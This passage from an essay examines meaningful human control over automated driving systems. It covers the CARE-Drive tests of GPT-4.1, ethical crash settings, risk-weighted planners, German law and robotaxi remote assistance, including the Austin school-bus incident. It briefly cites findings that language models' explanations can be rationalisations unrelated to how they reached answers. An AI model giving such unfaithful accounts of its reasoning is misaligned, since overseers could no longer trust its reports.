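
Another approach changes the reasons and leaves out human feelings. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) applies it to vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and reply in words. Developers are exploring these models as a way to interpret traffic and recommend manoeuvres. The researchers tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, no longer the newest models, on a case much like the trip to the station. A car has been following a cyclist for 24 seconds on a road with a double solid line. The other lane is clear, but crossing the line is illegal. Most of the experts the team had consulted in earlier work recommended overtaking anyway.

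The researchers asked each model what the car should do, 30 times in each condition. Without further guidance, every model chose to stay behind the cyclist every time. The researchers then added 13 kinds of reason that the experts had mentioned, including safety, legality, comfort and fairness, and told the models always to put avoiding physical harm first. With these additions, the largest model chose to overtake in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when it was also told to reason step by step or to compare the options. The smallest model chose to overtake only with one of these reasoning instructions, in 8 runs with one and 11 with the other.

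These results show that stated reasons can change a model's recommendation, but the results were not stable. When the researchers reran the largest model on the same scene, the overtaking rate ranged from 50% to 97%, depending on the reasoning instruction and the explanation length allowed.

They then added an oncoming vehicle and varied the circumstances. From the results they calculated how likely the model was to overtake as each circumstance changed on its own:

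| Circumstance | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Starting point: oncoming vehicle 1.7 seconds from a collision, 12 seconds behind the cyclist | 12% |
| Oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds from a collision | 74% |
| Another vehicle waiting behind the car | 35% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist | 12% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 6% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The response to the oncoming vehicle makes sense. The response to the passenger is the reverse of what one would expect, although one could argue that a good driver becomes more careful when someone presses them to hurry. The effect in the last row is the largest and the hardest to defend. The length of an explanation is no reason for or against overtaking, so a process that tracked reasons should hardly react to it.

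In the calibration runs, the model took roughly 17 to 20 seconds to answer with no limit on length, and 4 to 6 seconds with a limit. Even the faster answers are too slow when a car has about half a second to start braking for a child.

Suryana and colleagues report an association between reasons and decisions, and do not claim to have shown what caused the decisions inside the model. Their standard of success is also a problem, because the same behaviour can pass or fail depending on whose ranking of reasons the tester adopts. The team chose the set-up that agreed most often with the experts, who wanted the car to break the law. Under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's illustrative scheme, the traffic law would probably outweigh the wish to get past, so the car that stayed behind would be the one that tracked reasons correctly.

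### Objections to the account

Designing for tracking requires knowing which reasons are relevant, and the account doesn't settle that. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) set out to resolve an ambiguity in the idea and make it easier to apply. A "reason" can be whatever moves a person to act, such as the passenger's hurry, or something that really counts in favour of an action whether or not anybody cares about it, such as the cyclist's safety. A getaway car tracks reasons of the first kind very well, while a car designed to track the second kind might respond to reasons that nobody involved in the trip actually has.

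Santoni de Sio and colleagues reply that choosing the relevant people and reasons is up to society, and that nobody can or should standardise the choice once and for all. This is fair, since a theory of control doesn't have to contain a complete theory of ethics. But until somebody with the authority to do so has chosen the reasons, we can't say whether a given car is under meaningful human control.

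Another worry is that a car could respond to good reasons without anyone having told it to. Suppose a car learns from recordings of human drivers to leave extra room for wobbling cyclists. No engineer thought of this, no manager approved it and no law requires it. The car responds to a relevant moral reason, but it seems odd to say that anyone controls it.

The reply is that tracking concerns what would happen if people's reasons changed. If experts decided that the extra room the company's cars leave was pushing them into oncoming traffic, and the cars then stopped leaving it, the behaviour would depend on human reasons. Tracing also requires someone who understands the behaviour and is accountable for it. The reply works only once the company has noticed what its cars are doing. Until then, the cars behave well by luck, and nobody controls that part of their behaviour.

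The objection to tracing is about foresight:

1. Tracing requires a person who understands what the system can do.
2. Nobody can predict how a system that has learned from data will behave in every new situation.
3. So when such a system does something unforeseen, nobody passes the tracing test.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because we can't fairly blame people for what the machines do if those people could neither predict nor control it.

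The conclusion goes too far, because understanding a system doesn't require predicting each thing it does. A man who gets drunk and then drives can't foresee which pedestrian he will hit, and by the time he hits her he may be incapable of responding to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza still held such people responsible, because the harm can be traced to an earlier choice whose risks the person could reasonably have been expected to know. Similarly, an engineer who knows that her cars sometimes misread roadworks can answer for the next such mistake without knowing where it will happen. The objection remains strong for failures of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, but these show that the system doesn't meet the tracing condition, not that the account is wrong.

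A learned driving policy might match good reasons only by coincidence. For example, a car might slow down outside schools because it has learned to associate lines of parked cars with slow driving. At drop-off time it appears to be responding to the children, but on a sports day, when children are outside and there is no line of parked cars, it drives past without slowing down.

In principle, the definition of tracking excludes this car, since it would not respond to the children if the queue weren't there. But testers need to identify such cars before a situation like the sports day arises, and they can try only a limited number of situations. Asking the system to explain itself may not help either. Suryana and colleagues cite research finding that language models' explanations can be rationalisations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

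Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a more robust remedy, in which the whole system has to respond to reasons but the car needn't recognise them itself. If the company sets a low speed for every street beside a school, the car will go slowly there whether or not it can recognise a child. People have then built their reason for slowing down into the rule, although the rule will also slow the car on days when the school is shut.

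### Is this command?

A car can be under someone's command without being under meaningful human control, and vice versa. If John's car has a designer who understands it and answers for it, it may be under meaningful human control even when it refuses his order. A car with a joystick that let its passenger drive at the cyclist would be under her command, in that it obeyed her, but it would not track the relevant moral reasons. Meaningful human control is less demanding than command in that nobody has to give an order or be able to forbid anything while the car is moving. It is more demanding in another way, since an ignorant or wicked person can still be in command.

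Responsiveness to human reasons is a reasonable replacement for direct command in emergency braking, where no order can arrive in time. A child in the road needs a car that stops for the reasons a decent driver would have, and someone who is accountable if it doesn't. It is a poor replacement in route choice, because the passenger has minutes to say what she wants, and guessing her reasons is no substitute for asking her. If a car took her home because it had calculated that she was too tired for a party, it might be tracking her reasons accurately, but she would still be right to object.

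Even in braking, responsiveness to human reasons depends on earlier human command. Someone has to decide whether the car gives a cyclist 1.5 metres or 2, and whose safety comes first when there isn't enough room. If the people who decide have recognised authority and the car follows their decision, that decision is a command, even though they made it months earlier and for every car in the fleet.

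## Instructions given before the crash

If a manager can order a 2-metre gap beside cyclists months in advance, perhaps someone can order an emergency swerve in the same way. A standing order is an instruction that a person fixes before a situation arises and that the ADS applies when it does. The case for treating it as command runs as follows:

1. A person can command an act by ordering it in advance for a certain kind of situation.
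2. People can tell an ADS in advance how to choose when every manoeuvre puts somebody at risk.
3. The ADS follows the instruction when such a situation arises.
4. So people can command a swerve that nobody has time to order.

The passenger or owner, the manufacturer or the legislature could give the order. To see what each would be deciding, suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a robotaxi. The car can brake in its lane, which may not be enough to avoid the pedestrian, or swerve towards a cyclist and a wall. All the numbers are invented, and harm is scored from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible injury).

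| Manoeuvre | Person at risk | Chance of a collision | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Pedestrian | 50% | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Swerve | Cyclist | 15% | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Swerve | Passenger | 30% | 0.2 | 0.06 |

If everyone counts equally, the expected harm is 0.15 from swerving and 0.20 from braking, so the car swerves. If the passenger counts *k* times as much as the others, the weighted harm from swerving is 0.09 + 0.06*k*. This exceeds 0.20 when *k* is above about 1.8, so the car brakes. Whoever sets *k* decides who bears the risk, as with the price of an injury in route planning.

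### A dial for the passenger

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagined letting the passenger set how much weight the car gives her life relative to other people's. Their simplest dial has three positions: altruistic, which puts other people first; impartial; and egoistic, which puts the passenger first. A finer version runs from 0 to 1. At 0.6, the passenger's life has a weight of 0.6 and anyone else's has 0.4, so hers counts 1.5 times as much.

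In one example, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing someone else. With the dial at 0.6, the weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying on course, so the car swerves. If the other person's risk were 70%, the weighted risk of staying on course would be only 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although an impartial car would still swerve. In the emergency with the pedestrian, the car would switch from swerving to braking at a dial setting of about 0.65.

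Contissa and colleagues gave a legal reason for letting the passenger choose. Courts may excuse a driver who kills someone to save his own life, because he acted out of necessity. A programmer may not have that excuse, because she is in no danger herself. A passenger who uses a dial to set how strongly the car favours her is making a choice about her own life, so she might still be excused. But at a setting of 0.95, the car would take an action certain to kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubted that this would be lawful and left each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow, so legislatures would still need to limit the dial.

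The philosopher Jason Millar also wanted the user to choose. In his tunnel problem, described in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, a child blocks the entrance to a tunnel on a mountain road, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant. Millar drew on medical ethics, where a patient can have an implanted defibrillator switched off and a doctor who refused would be substituting his own judgement for the patient's. In Millar's view, designers who settle the tunnel problem for the occupant are also substituting their judgement for the occupant's.

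The analogy supports only half of the dial's settings, because a patient who refuses a shock risks her own life and not someone else's. Respect for an occupant's autonomy may entitle her to accept more danger than an impartial car would give her, but it's hard to see how it could entitle her to pass danger on to others, as she does to the child when she chooses the egoistic setting.

In *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014), the philosopher Patrick Lin opposed adjustable settings altogether, although he cited a survey in which 44% of respondents wanted a personal setting and only 12% wanted the manufacturer to choose. He argued that letting users choose would not free the manufacturer from blame, since it would still have written the algorithm that made someone a target and offered customers the option of using it. Users would be worse off too. We may forgive a driver who jerks the wheel in panic,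 but someone who foresees an injury when she chooses her setting has arguably premeditated it. Lin meant this as a warning, but it also supports the view that choosing a setting is giving an order, because people can premeditate only what is up to them.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller objected that personal settings would leave everyone less safe. Suppose a population of a million has ten dilemmas a year. Each involves one passenger and three pedestrians, and everyone is equally likely to be in any of these positions. The table gives one person's yearly risk of death, in chances per million.

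| | Other cars save the greater number | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car saves the greater number | 10 | 40 |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 30 |

She cuts her own risk by choosing the protective car, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is 30 in a million instead of 10. Gogoll and Müller concluded that the state should impose a single setting. Bracanović quotes the maxim they proposed for it in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

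Tomislav Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a mandatory setting replaces the individual's judgement with the state's and uses the people it sacrifices merely as means. It might also spread fear, as a lottery that killed healthy people for their organs would. He thinks cars should have no rules for choosing one life over another.

But a car without such rules still has to do something. If engineers make it brake in its lane every time, they have still given it a standing order, and the pedestrian bears the whole 0.20. They have not compared her with the cyclist, which may matter morally.

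The debate about owners' crash settings is partly out of date for robotaxis. Waymo owned every car in its roadworks recall, so the company is the owner in its fleet. Adding a dial for these settings to the app would be technically simple, but a passenger in a hurry would probably leave it on the default, which the company would choose.

### What people say they want

A legislature or company that is to give the order on everyone's behalf might start by asking people what they want. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans, who received 25 cents each.

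| Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | With a relative imagined on board, the median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected them and 19 for one that would sacrifice them |
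| 4 | 267 | A car that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points out of 100 for morality but 33 for wanting to buy it |
| 5 | 376 | Average support for legally requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale |
| 6 | 393 | The median likelihood of buying was 59 without government regulation and 21 with it |

Survey participants admired cars that would sacrifice their passengers and wanted other people to have them. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a law requiring such cars could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed a safer technology. Their warning assumes that people would act on their survey answers, but the surveys asked about cars they couldn't yet buy. A robotaxi passenger chooses a car for only one ride, so she may care less about whether it would sacrifice her.

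*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used an online game in which a driverless car is about to crash and the player chooses who dies. Each session had 13 accidents. The game varied nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

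Players most clearly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. They had much weaker preferences for sparing women and pedestrians. Among the 492,921 players who answered questions about themselves, no trait such as income or religion reversed a preference. However, countries fell into three groups that differed in the strength of some preferences.

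Players chose to visit the site, so they don't represent their countries. The game's design also limits what legislators can learn from it, because players had to favour one victim or the other, as the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray pointed out in 2020. When the two researchers added the option of treating both alike, most people chose it. A designer who gave children extra weight because of the original results might therefore be following a preference that the format produced.

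Julian De Freitas and colleagues proposed in 2021 that testers should examine a car's common sense in ordinary traffic instead of its answers to dilemmas. Awad and colleagues themselves denied that policymakers must follow public opinion, though they thought a government that gave children no priority would have to explain why and should expect a backlash after the first death. A legislature can sensibly use surveys to learn which rules it will have to defend, but a majority of players has no authority over the people a car might hit.

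### The manufacturer's weights

A car needs some way to compare manoeuvres before it leaves the factory, so manufacturers can't wait for a consensus. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that makes the comparison explicit. Like most planners, it scores many possible paths and follows the best one, but it estimates the risk to each road user separately, as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. It considers a path that exceeds a "maximum acceptable risk" only if nothing better exists. The planner normally scores paths on risk, comfort and progress combined, but if no path is good enough, it scores them on risk alone.

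The planner estimates harm mainly from how much each party's speed would change. If an 1,800 kg car at 30 km/h hits a stationary 90 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 28.6 km/h (1,800/1,890 × 30), while the car's changes by only 1.4 km/h. The researchers fitted the relation between speed and injury to American crash records. They deliberately left out personal characteristics such as age and sex.

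The risk cost combines several principles. One minimises the average risk, another minimises the differences in risk between people, and another minimises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A further term discounts the risk to people who created the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. Without that discount, the emergency with the pedestrian comes out like this:

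| Principle | Cost of braking | Cost of swerving | Cheaper manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.067 | 0.050 | Swerve |
| Differences in risk | 0.133 | 0.060 | Swerve |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.400 | 0.600 | Brake |
| Total, with equal weights | 0.600 | 0.710 | Brake |

The car brakes when the planner treats the three principles equally, although it swerved when the three people were treated equally. The result also depends on a setting that few outsiders would notice. The greatest-harm principle ignores probability, so the planner can reduce that principle's influence by raising the harm to a power. The table uses a power of 1. The car still brakes at a power of 4, but at 5 it swerves into the cyclist's path.

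The discount for responsibility can also change the outcome. Suppose the planner considered only total risk and the pedestrian had crossed against a red light. A discount of more than a quarter would bring her risk of 0.20 below the 0.15 for swerving, and the car would brake instead of swerving. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that software can't judge such cases precisely, since a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing danger.

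They compared their planner with a selfish one, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Over 2,000 simulated scenarios, their planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one did, and its own passengers to only slightly more. But the accidents that actually happened did similar harm to other road users under both planners. The simulation left out the responsibility discount because its road users didn't react to the car.

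The researchers weighted the principles equally in this trial but did not recommend any weights, because they thought society should choose them. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) continues research on such planners by addressing collective risk in motion planning.

Companies with cars on the road have disclosed far less. When Chris Urmson led Google's self-driving project, he said its cars would try hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other moving things. Ethics Alarms' *Self Driving Car Ethics* (2017), a blog post, quotes that ranking. It also quotes Wayne Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, who told the federal regulator that the public had a right to know whose life a car puts first. Urmson's ranking doesn't settle the invented emergency, because it puts the pedestrian and the cyclist in the same class, and it doesn't specify how much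 risk to a passenger the car would accept to avoid hitting either of them.

In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager, Christoph von Hugo, told *Car and Driver* that a car should save the people inside it. After an outcry, the company said that he had been misquoted and that neither programmers nor machines may weigh human lives. No robotaxi operator appears to publish the weights its software gives to different harms in a crash. If a car swerved into a cyclist, her family could not tell from public documents whether the engineers had intended that kind of choice.

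### What German law forbids

Germany has gone furthest in making such orders a public matter. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the federal transport minister issued 20 rules for automated driving. Several deal with unavoidable crashes:

- Protecting people takes priority over protecting animals and property.
- Designers may not distinguish between victims by personal features such as age or sex.
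- They may not offset victims against one another, although general programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- Those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

Readers disagree about what the rule on offsetting allows. Bracanović quotes the report's view that it is impermissible "to sacrifice one person in order to save several others". Awad and colleagues think the rule leaves this possibility open. Both readings have some basis in the text. The commission seems to have meant to distinguish lowering everyone's risk in advance from picking a victim once the danger has arisen. A risk-based planner blurs this distinction because it applies a general formula to the particular people in front of the car.

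In July 2021 Germany wrote some of these instructions into its Road Traffic Act. An autonomous car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid damaging one thing or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weight them by personal characteristics. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

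In the invented emergency, the law forbids the car to favour the pedestrian because she is 8 or to disfavour her because she is 80. It does not clearly forbid a *k* of 2 for the passenger, since sitting in a car is not a personal characteristic as age is. The commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people would count against that weight, but the statute does not repeat the rule. The legislature has forbidden some reasons for choosing between braking and swerving but has left the choice to the manufacturer.

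A ban on using personal characteristics is fairly easy to obey, because engineers can leave them out of the planner. But those characteristics can still affect its decisions indirectly. If a planner estimated each pedestrian's weight from their size, it would calculate that a collision would change a child's speed slightly more than an adult's, and so do the child slightly more harm. The child would get extra protection because of her weight rather than her age. That seems a legitimate reason, though the car would still treat her differently.

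### Does a standing order count as command?

People already give orders for situations they will not be there to judge. In many hospitals, a standing order lets a nurse inject adrenaline without first calling a doctor when a patient shows signs of a severe allergic reaction. A patient can refuse resuscitation months before her heart stops. Some warships carry guns that fire on incoming missiles automatically once the crew has switched them to that mode. If a gun shoots down a missile, it is fair to say the captain commanded it. These examples support the first premise of the reply, that a person can command an act in advance.

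A military case suggests what can go wrong with instructions given in advance. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both of its crew. Nobody had ordered the battery to fire on an ally, but the standing rules on missiles allowed it to fire in a case they were not meant for.

A standing order can apply to a case that the person giving it did not specifically foresee. The doctor who authorised the adrenaline had to foresee the kind of case, but not the particular patient. The German commission doubted that anyone could foresee even the kind of case in genuine dilemmas, because they depend on the details of the situation and on unpredictable behaviour. This doubt seems too strong for an order such as "weight everyone equally", which gives some answer whatever the details. It is a stronger objection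 to a detailed order, such as one to swerve whenever that saves two people.

A human recipient can also notice that an order doesn't fit the situation. A nurse who learns that the patient has fainted from fright can put the syringe down, and the officer on a ship's bridge can wake the master. An ADS might apply the formula to a case that the formula's author would have treated as an exception, with no time to ask anyone. Even the technical supervisor that German law requires for such cars could not answer within half a second. It is then doubtful that the author commanded that swerve, even though she commanded the policy that produced it.

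The second problem is that the car may not contain the order in any exact form. Geisslinger and colleagues wrote their weights into a formula, but a neural network trained on examples may contain no such weights and only tend to drive as if it did. Suppose that engineers want everyone to count equally and that the network chooses accordingly in 97% of simulated dilemmas. The engineers could still be said to command the car, just as officers command soldiers who sometimes misunderstand orders. But the network is likely to make most of its errors in situations unlike its training examples, and a real dilemma is probably one of these. Engineers can reduce the problem by adding a fixed rule outside the network that overrides its output, such as one that blocks any swerve into a space where the sensors detect a person.

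Dilemmas may also be too rare for anyone to check whether cars follow orders about them. If a fleet met one in every 100 million miles, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would have included two or three. An inspector would need to see cars follow an order in 29 dilemmas in a row to be 95% confident that they do so at least nine times in ten. At that rate of dilemmas, this would take 2.9 billion miles.

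An instruction for a rare situation is still an order, even though it is hard to know whether it will work. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are plainly orders, although no commander has ever had to act on one. It is uncertain whether a commander would obey them, just as it is uncertain whether a car would follow an instruction for a situation it has never encountered.

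Inspectors can examine routine driving as well as dilemmas. A car that passes between a lorry and a cyclist must choose how much room to leave on each side, and it does so thousands of times a day. The Moral Machine researchers told Inside Science that over millions of such situations, "either more cyclists will die, or more passengers will die", which they called the statistical trolley problem. An inspector could therefore use the gaps a company's cars leave to estimate how it weights cyclists against passengers, before any car has to swerve. If the gaps don't match the company's declared weights, its order isn't taking effect.

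It is harder to show that someone had the authority to give an instruction than to show that the instruction affected what the car did. A passenger may accept risks for herself, but she has no right to impose them on a cyclist. A legislature has the authority to decide how to weigh the passenger's safety against the cyclist's, but Germany's has mostly declined to use it. An engineer who raises an exponent in the car's formula from 4 to 5 has a kind of authority, because her employer may choose any weights that the law doesn't forbid, and the car will follow the formula. But if she was only adjusting the software to pass its tests and never considered what the number meant for a cyclist, she determined the outcome without knowing that she was giving an order.

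## Remote assistants

A remote assistant watches the street on a screen while the car is there, often while the car is stopped until the assistant responds. The assistant can therefore see the situation, unlike an engineer who adjusts the formula the cars apply, and has more time to decide than a passenger has in an emergency. But an assistant may determine what a car does without thinking of it as an order, because the question on the screen may only be whether some lights are flashing.

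### One request for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a company blog post, explains how its driverless cars get help in situations such as roadworks where the cones are unclear. The ADS sends a question, such as which lane is closed, and software passes it to an available assistant who has qualified to answer that type of question. The assistant can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, study a 3D image of what the ADS has detected, and rewind the video to see what led up to the question. Usually a short answer is enough. In harder cases, the assistant can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.

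The ADS compares the advice with what its sensors detect, and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, an assistant proposes a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that path. After handling a request, the assistant returns to a pool and takes the next one, which may come from another city.

Other American developers described their arrangements in letters to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compared its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Motional's cars send their own plan with a request for help, so the assistant may only have to approve it. May Mobility's staff approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the range the company has approved in advance.

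According to Waymo's letter, remote assistants answer a request in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the ADS usually resolves the question itself before they do. If nobody answers an Aurora lorry, it should make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway. If staff can't help a Motional car remotely, it stays in its minimal risk condition, and the company may send someone to it.

### Driving from a distance

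Waymo describes its ADS as "in control of the vehicle at all times", a claim Tesla does not make for its robotaxis. Tesla says in its letter that staff normally give advice, but can also change the destination, move the car a short way forwards or backwards, and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says the purpose is to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it.

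While in direct control of the vehicle, the Tesla employee is a remote driver in SAE International's sense. However, the letter makes direct control conditional on the ADS granting access. This is an unusual limit on the employee's authority, and it gives good reason to question whether the employee or the ADS is in command.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained staff member can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. The staff member would not steer the car, but would do more than advise it, by deciding that it should move and roughly where.

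From July 2028, a California law signed in September 2026 will require remote drivers to live in the United States and hold an American licence. Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) notes that the law distinguishes these drivers from staff who only send guidance or commands to the ADS. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines could presumably go on answering questions after the requirements take effect.

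### What the senator's investigation found

Markey had sent 14 questions to seven companies on 3 February 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, sets out what he learned. All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Most did give some figure for latency, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the assistant:

| Company | Can staff drive the car? | One-way latency |
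|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | No | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 milliseconds from the United States, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |

The senator's office treats this variation as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds of latency can make remote driving dangerous. It concedes that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. When an assistant takes several seconds to answer a question about a stationary car, an extra tenth of a second of latency makes little difference. Latency matters much more when someone is steering remotely. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.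 Tesla, the only company whose staff can drive remotely at that speed, gave no figure for its latency.

Waymo was also the only company with assistants overseas. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars. Half are in Arizona and Michigan, and half are in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one.

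Waymo's assistants look at a car only after a request arrives, so the ratio of 43 cars to each assistant is better compared to staffing in a call centre. The ratio doesn't show how often cars request help. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles each hour for every assistant on duty. If an answer takes 30 seconds and assistants are busy half the time, they answer one request for about every 6 miles driven. If they are busy for only two minutes an hour, they answer one for every 85 miles. Only the first figure would suggest that the cars need constant help.

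Waymo withheld the figure because it regards the data as a trade secret and thinks the number of requests reveals little about the ADS, which resolves most of them on its own. The second reason is a fair objection to publishing a raw count, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan, which would be a good measure of how much influence assistants have. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but these percentages don't show how often its cars need help.

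Companies can choose to publish how often their cars receive remote assistance. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, wrote that its cars were receiving it 2 to 4% of the time.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. His office announced that he was also working on a bill to set standards for assistants' location, qualifications and latency (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

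### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from that winter that shows the effect a single answer from a remote assistant can have.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus had stopped on the other side of the undivided road to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, as Texas law requires. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

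The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

The senator's office asked whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the video. Neither is a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and the bus had been stopped long enough for four cars to pass it, so a lag of 150 milliseconds is unlikely to have hidden its lights. The assistant may have misread the video or pressed the wrong button. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

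Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, for a different reason, which the company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Engineers had designed the ADS to keep out of the way of buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. The company linked 12 citations to this defect. It finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November, eight weeks before the assistant in Michigan answered "No".

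The violations continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 of them by late January. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, but could not require it to. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The company replied that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week without a collision, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year.

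Two federal investigations are unfinished. The NTSB opened one in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, so a final report may come in early 2027. NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 to determine whether the update was adequate, since most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the work was complete. NHTSA also wants to know what caused those later incidents. If assistants' answers caused some of them, an update to the car's own reasoning about blocking buses could not have prevented those. The Straits Times reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

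### An order or a fact?

The assistant in Michigan gave a wrong answer to a factual prompt but did not tell the car to go. If a taxi driver asks his passenger whether a bicycle is coming up on her side, and he pulls out after she wrongly says no, most people would say that she misinformed him but that he commanded the manoeuvre.

But a taxi driver can look for himself, and he knows that watching for bicycles isn't his passenger's job. A closer comparison is a train driver held at a signal that has failed at red. He contacts the signaller and may not pass until the signaller authorises it. The signaller has command over whether the train moves, despite being unable to drive it and perhaps knowing little more than whether the line ahead is clear.

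Whether the assistant was more like the passenger or the signaller depends on how the software used the answer. Waymo doesn't appear to have published this, but an invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that the car drives on only if it calculates a chance below 5% that the bus's signals are active. Its sensors put the chance at 60%. The engineers have assumed that assistants are wrong 2% of the time, whatever the true answer is. The standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence then gives:

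| Chance before the answer | Assumed error rate of assistants | Chance after "No" | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 3% | Drives on |
| 60% | 10% | 14% | Stays |
| 95% | 2% | 28% | Stays |

In the first row, the assistant's input makes the car move. In the second, the same input from the same person does not, because an engineer made a more pessimistic assumption about assistants. An assistant's power over the car therefore depends partly on the number an engineer chose for that assumption.

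In the last row, the ADS can overrule a person because its own evidence is strong, but an ADS with such strong evidence would seldom need to request help. Every company in Markey's investigation claimed that its ADS would ignore dangerous advice, and Zoox promised in its letter that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". However, an ADS can check guidance only against its own perception, and it requests help when that perception is unclear. The safeguard should work well against a proposed path through a cyclist, whom the sensors can detect, but much less well against a wrong answer to a question that the ADS could not resolve.

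The senator's office is right that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' claim, at least for the rules of the road. Passing the bus was illegal and risky, but there may have been nothing in the car's path to make the ADS reject the answer. The case is weaker evidence that the assistant's answer caused the car to move, because the NTSB gives the order of events but not the software's calculations, and earlier Waymos had driven past school buses because of a fault in the ADS.

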